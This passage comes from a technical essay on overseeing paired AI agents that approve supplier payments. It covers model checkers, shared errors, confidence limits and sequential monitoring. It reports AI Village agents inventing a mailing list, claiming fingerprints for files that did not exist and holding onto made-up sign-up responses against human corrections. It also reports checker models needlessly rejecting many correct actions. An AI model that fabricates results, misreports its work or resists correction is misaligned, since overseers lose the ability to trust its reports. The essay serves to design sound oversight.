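If half of the 40 again come from the invoice layout that both agents misread, B misses all 20 of those and 20% of the rest, so 24 go out, a miss rate of 60%. The table assumes that a person settles every challenge correctly, at the usual $4.

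| | B misses 20% | Shared errors raise this to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments that go out | 8 | 24 |
| Loss from wrong payments | $3,200 | $9,600 |
| Challenges | 80 | 64 |
| Justified challenges | 32 (40%) | 16 (25%) |
| Cost of human review | $320 | $256 |
| Total per day | $3,520 | $9,856 |

Full human review costs $4,000 a day, plus the cost of any wrong payments the reviewers miss. If B misses 20% of wrong payments, the pair is slightly cheaper and needs 8 hours of human work instead of 100. With these numbers, the pair costs more than perfect reviewers would once B misses more than about 23%. Whether the arrangement is worth having therefore depends on how many errors A and B share. Shared errors also reduce the number of challenges from 80 to 64, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in A's work.

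The 48 needless objections can also do damage. If A gave in to a quarter of them without evidence and the changed payments went out, 12 correct payments a day would become wrong, which is more than the 8 that B missed.

### Fixed program checks

A program can check an action before it takes effect without calling a model. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this on shell commands, the typed instructions that make a computer search files or start programs. The test set contained 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples written by people. The rest fell into four equal groups, each with one kind of planted fault: a program that did not exist, broken syntax, an invalid short option or an invalid long option. (An option is a code such as `-r` that changes what a command does.)

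The checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, usually in under three milliseconds per command. The checks for syntax and for missing programs caught every fault of those two kinds, which made up half of all the faults, and raised no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from the check on options, which compares each option with a list that software extracts from the tool's help text. In every case, the extraction had missed a valid option.

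Althoubi also tried settings with fewer false alarms. Checking only long options cut the false alarm rate to 2.3%, but the verifier then caught only 73.5% of the invalid commands. Ignoring options with a single dash and several letters cut the rate to 7.0% and did not lower the detection rate, but none of the planted errors had that form, so the test could not have revealed a loss.

Althoubi recommends that the exact checks block an action and the option check only warn. The payments company could do the same. It could block a payment at once if it has already paid that invoice number or if the invoice's lines don't add up to its total, because both are matters of fact. Comparing supplier names by similar spelling is less certain, so that check should open a challenge that A can answer.

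The 10.0% false alarm rate would matter more for payments than it did in the test. Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, so 97.5% of the alarms were correct. Only 4% of the payments are wrong, so with the same detection and false alarm rates, the company would get 38 correct alarms and 96 false ones a day.

The study was also limited to one Linux machine, and Althoubi created the faults by altering valid commands, whereas real agents may make different mistakes. The checks also don't catch a valid command that is the wrong one to run. Similarly, a program that checks payments would pass a well-formed payment for goods nobody ordered, unless the company had written a check against its orders.

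An objection should quote the disputed value and give the version number, because "the third line" may have become a different line. In a second experiment, on edits to program files, edits that gave their position by line number silently damaged the file in 99.1% of cases when the file had since shifted by one line. Edits that quoted the exact text to replace never did so, provided the software refused ambiguous matches.

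Program checks can also use what the agents have told each other. In the puzzle experiment, Peng and colleagues had the model propose four moves at each step. A program discarded any that broke the rules, repeated information or conflicted with the known clues, then played the first remaining move. With this filter, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 51% to 80%. The gain for payments could be much smaller, because a finance department doesn't have complete rules as a puzzle does. A high success rate also doesn't prove that two agents are checking each other, since some other models solved over 81% of the puzzles without exchanging any information, by guessing from patterns learned in training.

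*VReAct*'s pilot measured the effects of program checks and model judges separately. Programs made eight of the nine corrections, but the pilot had only 47 runs, on five questions with one small model.

### A second model as the checker

A model can judge matters that no written rule covers, such as whether an invoice for "site preparation, phase 2" corresponds to an order for groundwork, but it may approve almost anything. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested models from more than 13 families as judges of agents' work on websites, desktop computers and a simulated robot, over roughly 1,300 tasks. The models tended to approve faulty work, which the paper calls agreement bias, and some detected as few as 50% of failures. The bias persisted across more than 28 prompt designs, and the models often produced reasoning that justified the faulty work. Taking the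 majority of several verdicts did not solve the problem, because the verdicts tended to err in the same direction.

They got better results by splitting the check into two steps. The model first sees only the task and the starting situation, and describes what good work would look like. It then judges the agent's work against that description. This raised the failure detection rate by up to 25 percentage points. In the running example, B would use the invoice and the order to work out what the payment should be before opening A's payment.

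Newer models can err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct actions. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) planted ordinary errors in retail tasks such as refunds and had three recent commercial models judge one action at a time. The models caught 95–99% of the errors but also rejected 3–17% of correct actions. In a second set of tasks, which involved several apps, the same models rejected 31–59% of correct actions. At those rates, B would object to about 300 to 570 of the 960 correct payments.

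*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes one way this happens. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements. A model's results on one kind of work are therefore a poor guide to its results on another. The company has to use its own invoices to measure both B's misses and B's needless objections.

### Errors that two models share

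The table above assumed that shared errors exist and used a made-up number for them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On HELM, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models and where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

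These percentages are not miss rates. If B works out each payment for itself and compares the result with A's, it misses an error only when it makes the same one:

miss rate = P(B is wrong, given that A is wrong) × P(both give the same answer, given that both are wrong)

Kim and colleagues measured the second factor, how often two models' wrong answers match. If B is wrong on 30% of the payments that A gets wrong, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, B misses 18% of A's errors, or about 7 payments a day. If the answers match a third of the time, B misses 10%, or 4 payments. Two models would produce the same wrong amount if both read a subtotal as the total, whereas random mistakes would almost never match.

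Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If B runs on a more accurate model, it should make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them may be mistakes that A makes too.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found an even stronger effect in its field, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

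Using one model for both agents also risks making each agent more likely to accept the other's mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model had written some of the answers, but the judges did not know which model had written which. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was overall, all six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of the other models.

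However, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made mistakes on different cases when used as checkers. The sets of cases they got wrong overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding. This does not contradict Kim and colleagues, who looked only at questions that both models had got wrong. Two models can rarely fail on the same case and still tend to give the same wrong answer when they do. For payments, the overlap between their failures matters more, and the company can measure it by running both models on old invoices with known errors.

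### How agents talk each other into an error

Two models can share an error without exchanging messages, but communication can also produce false consensus when one agent takes the other's agreement as evidence. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 1,913 traces in which agents had settled on an answer too early. In 1,053 of them, agents agreed because others did or treated the agreement as proof. In 571, an early answer shaped the discussion and later rounds failed to change it.

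How the system describes one agent to the other also matters. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models followed a wrong majority more often when it was presented as part of their own group, and less often when it was presented as an outside group. A prompt that introduces A to B as a trusted teammate could therefore make B worse at checking A's work.

In an extreme case of this in the AI Village, four agents spent days looking for an invented contact list despite human corrections. Their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* explains that Claude Sonnet took o3's request to look up the list as an instruction to create a file. Sonnet named the empty file "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

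The search produced further false material. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet added three venues it had contacted, and o3 later added media outlets. According to the summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that were not there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary, and it may contain errors.

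An organiser also had to correct the agents' related belief that the event's sign-up form had received responses which were then lost. He told them that there had been no such responses, and that one agent had probably invented the claim before all of the agents recorded it in memory. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how memory makes such errors permanent. An agent can still check its action log during a session, but after several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it as fact.

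A challenge path could have stopped the search early. Sonnet would have objected that it found no such list and asked o3 where it was. If o3 had pointed to the new file, a program could have reported that the file was empty and that Sonnet had just created it. The human corrections would also have been binding, whereas in the Village the agents could weigh them against their own memories. The coordinating software would then have had to mark the claim as false in every agent's memory and in the shared files, since closing the challenge alone would have left the false entries in place.

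### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to hide A's answer until B has recorded its own. This prevents A's answer from influencing B's, but B has to do the work again, and it doesn't help when both misread the same invoice layout. Each check should also start in a new session. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had models look for them. A model that reviewed its own work a second time in the same session did clearly worse than the same model in a new session. Song also tried hiding the original requirements from reviewer models from other companies. That seemed to help the weaker reviewers slightly and made almost no difference to the strongest, so there is little reason to withhold the task along with A's answer.

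Another remedy is to run B on a different model. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the outside models, did no better than Claude.

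Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. These results come from a single author who matched findings to errors by program and did not check the matches by hand, and the original output of the Claude reviews no longer exists. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that models that check citations tend to make similar errors if they are similarly strict, so adding more of them provides little independent evidence. The AI Village already had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Reid and colleagues conclude that mixing models can weaken such a cascade without preventing it.

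Reid and colleagues also suggest a devil's advocate, an agent instructed to disagree. This can break up a consensus in which agents agree only because the others do, but the dissenter has no more information than they have. If it had to oppose every payment, it would raise 1,000 challenges a day, and 960 of them would be wrong. It makes more sense to use one for rare and serious actions, such as a change of bank details, and to require the same evidence from it as from anyone else. The company should also avoid giving it an impressive title, because *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found that labels of authority made models more likely to choose the endorsed answer, whether it was right or wrong.

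Different evidence can expose errors that the other remedies miss. In the fraud example, B would still read the altered supplier record and approve the payment even if it ran on another company's model and never saw A's answer. It could catch the fraud by comparing the account with the last one a person approved, stored in a record that A cannot change. *HALLMARK* reports a similar case, in which two models both missed 30 invented citations. Searching a database of publications might have exposed them.

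To catch errors from the misread layout, the company could ask suppliers to also send the invoice data in a structured file, and have a program compare the amounts. If this caught 15 of the 20 shared errors, 9 wrong payments would go out each day instead of 24, and the loss would fall from $9,600 to $3,600. The sources have to be independent, because a fraudster who sends a false invoice can send a matching data file with it.

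## Setting the confidence limit for a single decision

Most payments never lead to a challenge. In the running example, B passes 920 payments a day, of which 8 are wrong. If B shares many of A's errors, it passes 936, of which 24 are wrong. The company has to decide which of these payments can go out without a person looking at them. A confidence limit lets the coordinating software decide this for each payment based on its score.

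### Where the scores come from

The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model. Once B has checked a payment, the software asks it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, which takes one short model call. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* because they consider it the only one available to most users of leading commercial models. The method's weakness is that the rating comes from the model that did the work. If B has misread an invoice, it will probably base its rating on the same misreading.

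A second source is token probabilities. A model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for each one. If the provider supplies these probabilities, as some do, the software can combine them into a score with almost no extra computation. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested how well such scores from GPT-4o mini and four other models predicted success on four sets of tasks in which agents use tools, for example to change airline bookings. Its main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

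The results depended heavily on how the software combined the steps of a task. For one model on telecom support tasks, the probability of the first step gave an AUROC of 0.23, worse than guessing, while the average over all steps gave 0.73. Token probabilities measure only how expected the text was, given what the model had read, so an account number that A copies correctly from a falsified record can score very highly.

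The software can also have the agent repeat the task and measure how much the runs agree. Bouchard and Chauhan added three runs per task and either compared the tools the agent used or had another model judge whether two runs reached the same outcome. Agreement was often the best predictor of success, though asking the model for its confidence did best among the inexpensive methods in most settings, and no method was reliable for every model and task. Three extra runs roughly quadruple the cost, and for payments they would also have to run in a copy of the system where no money moves. Agreement also can't reveal an error that the agent repeats in every run, such as misreading an invoice layout the same way each time.

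Finally, a separate verifier can read the finished work and score it. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) describes one that needs only the record of a single run, without labelled examples or access to the model's internals, and costs $0.04 to $0.07 per score. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues used agents to review proposed software fixes, at $0.23 for an ordinary review and $0.52 for one that searched for bugs. At those prices, 1,000 scores a day would cost between $40 and $520, compared with $4,000 for human review. But a verifier can make the same errors as the agent it checks.

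### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the work is correct:

P(correct | score = s) = s

For example, 95% of payments with a score of 0.95 should be correct. "Correct" has to mean that the payment should have gone out. Matching the supplier record is not enough, because the fraudulent payment also matched it.

A calibrated score can still be useless for setting a limit. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated. Since 96% of A's payments are correct, a program that gave every payment a score of 0.96 would be calibrated, but no limit would separate the 40 wrong payments from the rest. The score also has to rank correct work above wrong work, which AUROC measures.

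The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The software groups cases by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct cases in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For payments, a serious problem can remain even when the ECE is small. If payments with a score of 0.99 are correct 98% of the time, the gap is only 0.01, but the company gets twice as many errors as it expects. A whole-number scale from 0 to 100 is also coarse in this range, since it has only two values at or above 99%.

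### How overconfident agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and ranking for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general research tasks from the GAIA test and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, then rated their own confidence. Newer models were clearly better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models. On GAIA, most models' ratings helped somewhat to identify correct answers, but this ability did not improve noticeably over time and declined in some of the most recent models.

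The airline tasks resemble payments more closely, because the agents change bookings and issue refunds in a database. Rabanser and colleagues found that all the agents were severely overconfident on these tasks, with modest improvement only in newer Claude models. Keeping the highest-rated answers worked no better than keeping a random selection, except with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, where it worked somewhat better.

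These results are rough because they come from only 26 tasks. The test originally had 50 airline tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. Dropping those tasks improved the agents' measured calibration, because an agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. The payments company would make the same mistake if it measured B against careless human checks.

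Kaddour and colleagues found large gaps between estimated and actual success rates on 100 difficult software repairs. After one agent wrote a repair, another agent running on the same model estimated the chance that it was correct. The table shows the average estimates and the actual success rates. The last column gives the estimates when the prompt told the reviewing agent to look for bugs.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate, ordinary review | Estimate, search for bugs |
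|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

In one case, a repair added a missing field to a list, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer prompted to search for bugs noticed that a later part of the program would still leave the field out, and gave it 25%. The repair failed. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-search prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by nearly the same amount, so it didn't make the model better at telling them apart.

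Recalibration can fix that kind of uniform error with less effort. The company takes past cases with known outcomes and fits a curve that converts each raw score into the success rate observed at that score. Kaddour and colleagues used this method to reduce GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. However, their curve does not change the order of the scores, and the model's ordinary reviews had an AUROC of only 0.58. Most of the recalibrated scores must therefore lie fairly close to 35%, so a limit would do little to separate successes from failures.

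Other studies also report overconfidence. In *Blind Spots* (2026), three models predicted their success on computer tasks before starting, and their average predictions were 13 to 41 percentage points too high. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that all the models tested were overconfident, though most could rank tasks better than chance. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their overly optimistic estimates. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

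The tools an agent uses also affect its confidence. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), web search made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less so, probably because code gives a definite result and search results are often ambiguous. An agent that reads supplier emails may therefore need a different correction from one that checks totals with a program.

The company has to check a sample of its own payments and count the errors at each score level, because a raw score of 0.99 may not mean a 1% chance of error.

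### Finding the limit from costs

Coverage is the share of cases that the system releases without review, and the released-error rate is the share of those that are wrong. For a limit λ,

coverage = P(score ≥ λ)

released-error rate = P(wrong | score ≥ λ)

A higher limit reduces coverage. If the scores rank the work well, it also reduces the released-error rate. The costs determine how much coverage is worth giving up for a lower released-error rate.

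Let p be the probability that a payment is wrong. Releasing it costs p × $400 on average. Reviewing it costs $4, if the reviewer catches every error. Review is therefore worth its price when p × $400 is more than $4, which means when p is above 1%. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, a review saves 0.7 × p × $400, and p has to be above about 1.4%. In general, review is worthwhile when

p > cost of a review / (share of errors that reviewers catch × cost of an error)

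With a calibrated score, p is 1 minus the score, so the limit is 0.99 with perfect reviewers and about 0.986 with reviewers who catch 70% of errors.

The $400 is an average, and the limit should change with the amount at risk. If a wrong payment of $40,000 would lose the full amount, a perfect review is worth $4 even at an error probability of 0.01%. No score based on an agent's own rating is precise enough to establish a probability that low, so a person should review very large payments whatever their score.

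Suppose first that the company knows only how many errors B misses and has no scores for individual payments. If 8 of the 920 payments that B passes are wrong, the released-error rate is 0.87%. Reviewing all 920 would cost $3,680 and save at most $3,200, so the company may release them without review. If 24 of 936 are wrong, the rate is 2.6%. Reviewing them would cost $3,744 and save $9,600 if reviewers caught every error, or $6,720 if they caught 70%, so the company should not release them without review.

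Useful scores allow a better choice than releasing everything or nothing. Suppose the 936 payments have these invented scores and errors:

| Score | Payments | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or higher | 600 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 0.97 to 0.99 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
| 0.90 to 0.97 | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Below 0.90 | 36 | 10 | 28% |

With perfect reviewers, the possible limits compare as follows:

| Limit | Coverage | Released-error rate | Reviews | Daily cost of reviews and errors |
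|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 64% | 0.50% | 336 | $2,544 |
| 0.97 | 85% | 0.75% | 136 | $2,944 |
| 0.90 | 96% | 1.56% | 36 | $5,744 |
| None | 100% | 2.56% | 0 | $9,600 |

A limit of 0.97 keeps the released-error rate below 1%, but a limit of 0.99 costs less, because the 200 payments between the two limits cost $800 to review and the 3 errors among them cost $1,200 if released. The 1% threshold applies to each payment, or to each group of payments with similar scores, because a group can be worth reviewing even when the average error rate is below 1%. The limit of 0.99 also requires about 34 hours of review a day, and the company may not have enough reviewers.

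The invented scores are also favourable, because most of the wrong payments score low. If B misreads an invoice layout without noticing anything odd, the 20 shared errors could all have scores above 0.99. More than 3% of the top 600 payments would then be wrong, and releasing them would cost more than reviewing them. The company would have to check every payment or use independent evidence, such as the suppliers' structured invoice files.

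### How many checked payments a guarantee requires

Eight errors in 920 is a reasonable basis for a decision about costs, but it does not prove the error rate is below 1%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 1.6%.

To make a firm claim, the company can check a random sample of released payments. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no error among *n* payments would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. If the company checks 299 payments and finds no error, it can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the released-error rate is below 1%. To allow for one error, it needs 473 payments, and for two errors it needs 628. It has to choose the sample size in advance, since adding payments until the result looks good would weaken the claim.

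Checking 299 payments takes about 30 hours and costs $1,196, but a good system can easily fail the test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of finding no errors in 299 payments is 22%. At the example's rate of 0.87%, the chance is 7%. A company that expects a rate just under 1% needs to check thousands of payments.

The checks also have to be accurate. If the people who check the sample catch only 70% of errors, a true error rate of 1% looks like 0.7%, and the company needs 427 payments without a visible error instead of 299. It would be better to have two people check each sampled payment, or to confirm the details with the supplier.

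The sample must come from the payments that the limit would release. Payments that B rejected, or old invoices with planted errors, would give a misleading result. The claim holds only while the invoices and the model stay the same, so the company should keep checking a small random sample of released payments.

### Trying several limits on the same data

Companies rarely know the right limit in advance. If a company tries ten limits on the same sample and picks the lowest one that passes, it is more likely to be misled by luck than if it had tested only one. Suppose all ten limits have a true error rate of 1%. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing the test, and if the results were unrelated, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%. The actual chance is lower because the results are related (a payment above one limit is also above every lower limit), but it can still be well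 above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of limits. With ten limits, each has to pass at 0.5%, which requires 528 payments without an error instead of 299. *Learn then Test* (2021) provides a more general method. For each limit, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and it permits only the limits for which the data reject that hypothesis. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that this kind of guarantee holds however good or bad the model is. If the scores are poor, few or no limits will pass.

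*Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a less wasteful correction to decide when to trust a language model's judgement. The software tests the limits from strictest to loosest, stops at the first failure, and uses the last limit that passed. Each test can use the full 5%, because the software can only choose a bad limit if the first bad limit in the sequence passes by luck, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The company has to fix the order before it looks at the data.

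Suppose the company checks 2,000 of the payments that B passed, and the results follow the invented table above. A limit of 0.99 leaves 1,282 payments with 6 errors. With 6 errors, the company needs at least 1,182 payments to claim an error rate below 1%, so this limit passes the test. A limit of 0.97 leaves 1,709 payments with 13 errors. The observed error rate is only 0.76%, but with 13 errors the company would need more than 2,000 payments to make the same claim. This limit therefore fails, and the company uses 0.99. Checking the sample costs $8,000, while the 0.99 limit saves about $7,000 a day compared with releasing everything.

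*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) instead keeps an expected loss at or below a target. The method works directly when raising the limit can never increase the loss. For example, the company might want at most 1% of all the payments that B passes to be both wrong and released. With 999 checked payments, the method picks the lowest limit that releases no more than 9 wrong ones. It also counts the next, unchecked payment as a released error, which brings the total to 10 out of 1,000, or 1%.

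The released-error rate does not behave this way, because a higher limit can remove correct payments and leave the wrong ones. If 1 of 10 released payments is wrong and a higher limit removes 5 correct ones, the rate rises from 10% to 20%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that the original method can fail badly in such cases and adds a margin to correct it:

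margin = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

α is the target error rate, *n* is the number of checked cases, and K is how many places in the ranking the limit can move when the software leaves out one case. The company can estimate the average of K, written E[K], by repeatedly resampling its data. With a target of 1%, about 2,000 checked payments and an average K of 5, the margin is about 0.5 percentage points. That is half the total error the company wanted to allow, so it would have to aim for a much lower error rate. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that the extra risk from searching through many limits grows only logarithmically with their number and shrinks as the data grow.

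Learn then Test fits the payments company better than conformal risk control because it supports a claim about the particular limit the company will use for months. Conformal risk control guarantees only an average over the samples the company might have drawn. Both methods assume one decision per payment, so checking a score repeatedly while an agent works requires a different method.

A system can also have two confidence limits. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a model that is too uncertain to judge a case gets a second attempt in a different mode before it abstains. The second attempt raised coverage, and the guarantee on the error rate still held with both limits. The payments company could give B the purchase order and delivery note for an uncertain payment before involving a person.

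### Combining the scores of two agents

Suppose A and B each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether an invoice is a duplicate. Each is right 90% of the time, and wrong answers are equally likely in either direction. If their errors are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. They therefore agree in 82% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (81/82). If their errors always coincide, they agree every time and are right in 90% of cases, so B's agreement adds no information.

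Most pairs lie somewhere in between. If q is the share of cases in which both are wrong,

P(right | they agree) = (0.8 + q) / (0.8 + 2q)

With q = 5%, for example, the agents agree in 90% of cases and are right in 94.4% of those. If two agents that are each 90% accurate agree much more than 82% of the time, they share errors, and the company should trust their agreement less.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. Kim and colleagues found that two older models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced a connection between the models. Before each software repair began, Kaddour and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic predict whether it would succeed. The three models made the same prediction in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these shared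 predictions were right. When the models searched finished repairs for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

If the errors are independent and both scores are calibrated, the company can combine the scores as odds, the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong:

combined odds = (odds from A × odds from B) / odds before either score

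The division is necessary because both scores already reflect that most payments are correct. In the example, the odds that a payment is correct are 960 to 40, or 24, before either agent scores it. A score of 0.99 has odds of 99, so two such scores have combined odds of 99 × 99 / 24, or about 408, which is a probability of 99.76%. Without the division, the result would be 99.99%, and the company would expect far fewer errors than it gets. If the agents' errors coincide, even 99.76% is too high, and the probability remains 99%.

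When the agents do separate steps and both must be right, multiplying their confidence scores gives the probability of success only if the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues show how large the error can be with two steps that each succeed half the time. The product is 25%, but the task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed in the same cases, and never if they succeed in opposite cases.

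Taking the lower of two scores is a more cautious rule. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to estimates that the same model made before and after the work. Compared with using only the later estimate, the rule reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5, but both models remained heavily overconfident.

The company can measure error rates directly instead of assuming that the agents' errors are independent. It sorts checked payments into groups by both scores, such as those where A and B are both above 0.99, and measures the error rate in each group. This rate includes errors that the agents share. The drawback is that each group needs 299 checked payments without an error before the company can claim a rate below 1%, and more if it tests several groups at once. A company of this size can probably support only two or three broad groups.

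## Monitoring a long run without raising too many false alarms

A payment needs only one decision, but other tasks take many steps, and a check at the end may come too late. Suppose the pair also reconciles 200 supplier accounts each month. Each account takes one run of about 20 steps, in which A matches invoices with payments and B checks the matches. After every step, a verifier, such as a third model, reads the trace and scores how likely the run is to end with the right balance. Of the 200 runs, 192 would end with the right balance and 8 would not.

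Suppose the company uses a limit that flags 2% of sound runs when the monitor applies it once. If the monitor applies it after each of the 20 steps and the checks are independent, a sound run has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of passing them all. The monitor would then stop 33% of sound runs, about 64 a month. With 50 steps, it would stop 64% of them.

Real checks are not independent because their scores depend on much of the same trace, so the true false alarm rate for the whole run could be from 2% to 33%, or slightly higher. The Bonferroni correction would limit each check's false alarm rate to 0.1%, which keeps the total at or below 2% however the checks are related. But the company has to know the maximum number of steps in advance, and checks this strict may catch few failures.

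Calibrated scores don't solve the problem either. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a verifier checks each run once. The verifier gives 99% of runs a score of 0.005 and the rest a score of 0.5, and both scores match the actual success rates. A monitor that stops every run scoring below 0.01 would stop about half of all successful runs, because out of 100,000 runs, 495 with the low score and 500 with the high score succeed. The 0.01 threshold doesn't limit the false alarm rate to 1%, because a calibrated score is the probability that a run with that score succeeds, while the false alarm rate is the proportion of successful runs that the monitor stops.

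### Adding up the evidence

A sequential test is designed for repeated checks. E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues first published in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, compares two hypotheses about a run:

- The run is sound, and its scores follow the pattern of past successful runs.
- The run will fail, and its scores follow the pattern of past failed runs.

After step *t*, the monitor computes the likelihood ratio

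Lₜ = P(scores so far | the run will fail) / P(scores so far | the run is sound)

The ratio starts at 1 and rises when the scores look more like those of a failed run. Suppose the verifier gives a low score at 10% of steps in sound runs and at 40% of steps in failing runs, independently at each step. A low score then multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a normal score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. Here are the first four steps of two runs:

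| Step | Run 1 | Ratio | Run 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | 4.0 | low | 4.0 |
| 2 | normal | 2.7 | normal | 2.7 |
| 3 | normal | 1.8 | low | 10.7 |
| 4 | normal | 1.2 | low | 42.7 |

A simple limit would have stopped both runs at the first low score. The ratio lets Run 1 recover, while the evidence against Run 2 keeps growing.

The mathematician Jean Ville found a safe threshold for such a ratio in 1939. Ville's inequality gives

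P(Lₜ ≥ 1/α at any step | the run is sound) ≤ α

where α is the false alarm rate the company is willing to accept. For 5%, the threshold is 20, and Run 2 crosses it at step 4. The run can have any number of steps, and the company doesn't have to know the number in advance.

In a sound run, the ratio is multiplied by 4 with a probability of 10% and by 2/3 with a probability of 90%, so on average it stays the same (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1). It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with $1. If many gamblers play and each one quits on reaching $20, their average remains $1. At most 5% of them can reach $20, because nobody can have less than $0 and a larger share of winners would bring the average above $1.

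According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the bound is quite tight in practice, so the company gives up little by using it. The likelihood ratio is also the best choice of evidence in the sense that, among all quantities that obey this kind of bound, its logarithm grows fastest on average in a failing run. The ratio can still grow slowly. With the probabilities above, it typically takes about ten steps, or half of a reconciliation, to reach 20 in a failing run.

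### Setting the threshold from past runs

The company doesn't know the two probabilities in the ratio. E-valuator estimates the ratio by training a simple statistical model, called a classifier, for each step. The classifier takes the scores so far and estimates the probability *g* that the run is sound. If π is the share of past runs that were sound, the estimated ratio is

Lₜ = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

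In the example, 96% of runs are sound, so the second factor is 24. If *g* falls to 80%, the ratio is 0.25 × 24 = 6. The ratio reaches 20 when *g* falls to about 55%.

An estimated ratio is no longer exactly a fair game (a martingale), so Ville's threshold can allow more false alarms than the target rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested this version of e-valuator on two models' math answers. On one of them, Mistral 7B, the false alarm rate exceeded the target at both 5% and 10%.

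E-valuator's main version therefore takes its threshold from past runs. It sets aside some successful runs that were not used to train the classifiers, computes the ratio at every step, and records each run's highest value. It then sorts these values and picks one as the threshold, based on α and on δ, the accepted risk that an unlucky sample gives a threshold with a false alarm rate above α. The method still controls false alarms if the ratio is badly estimated, though it will catch fewer failures.

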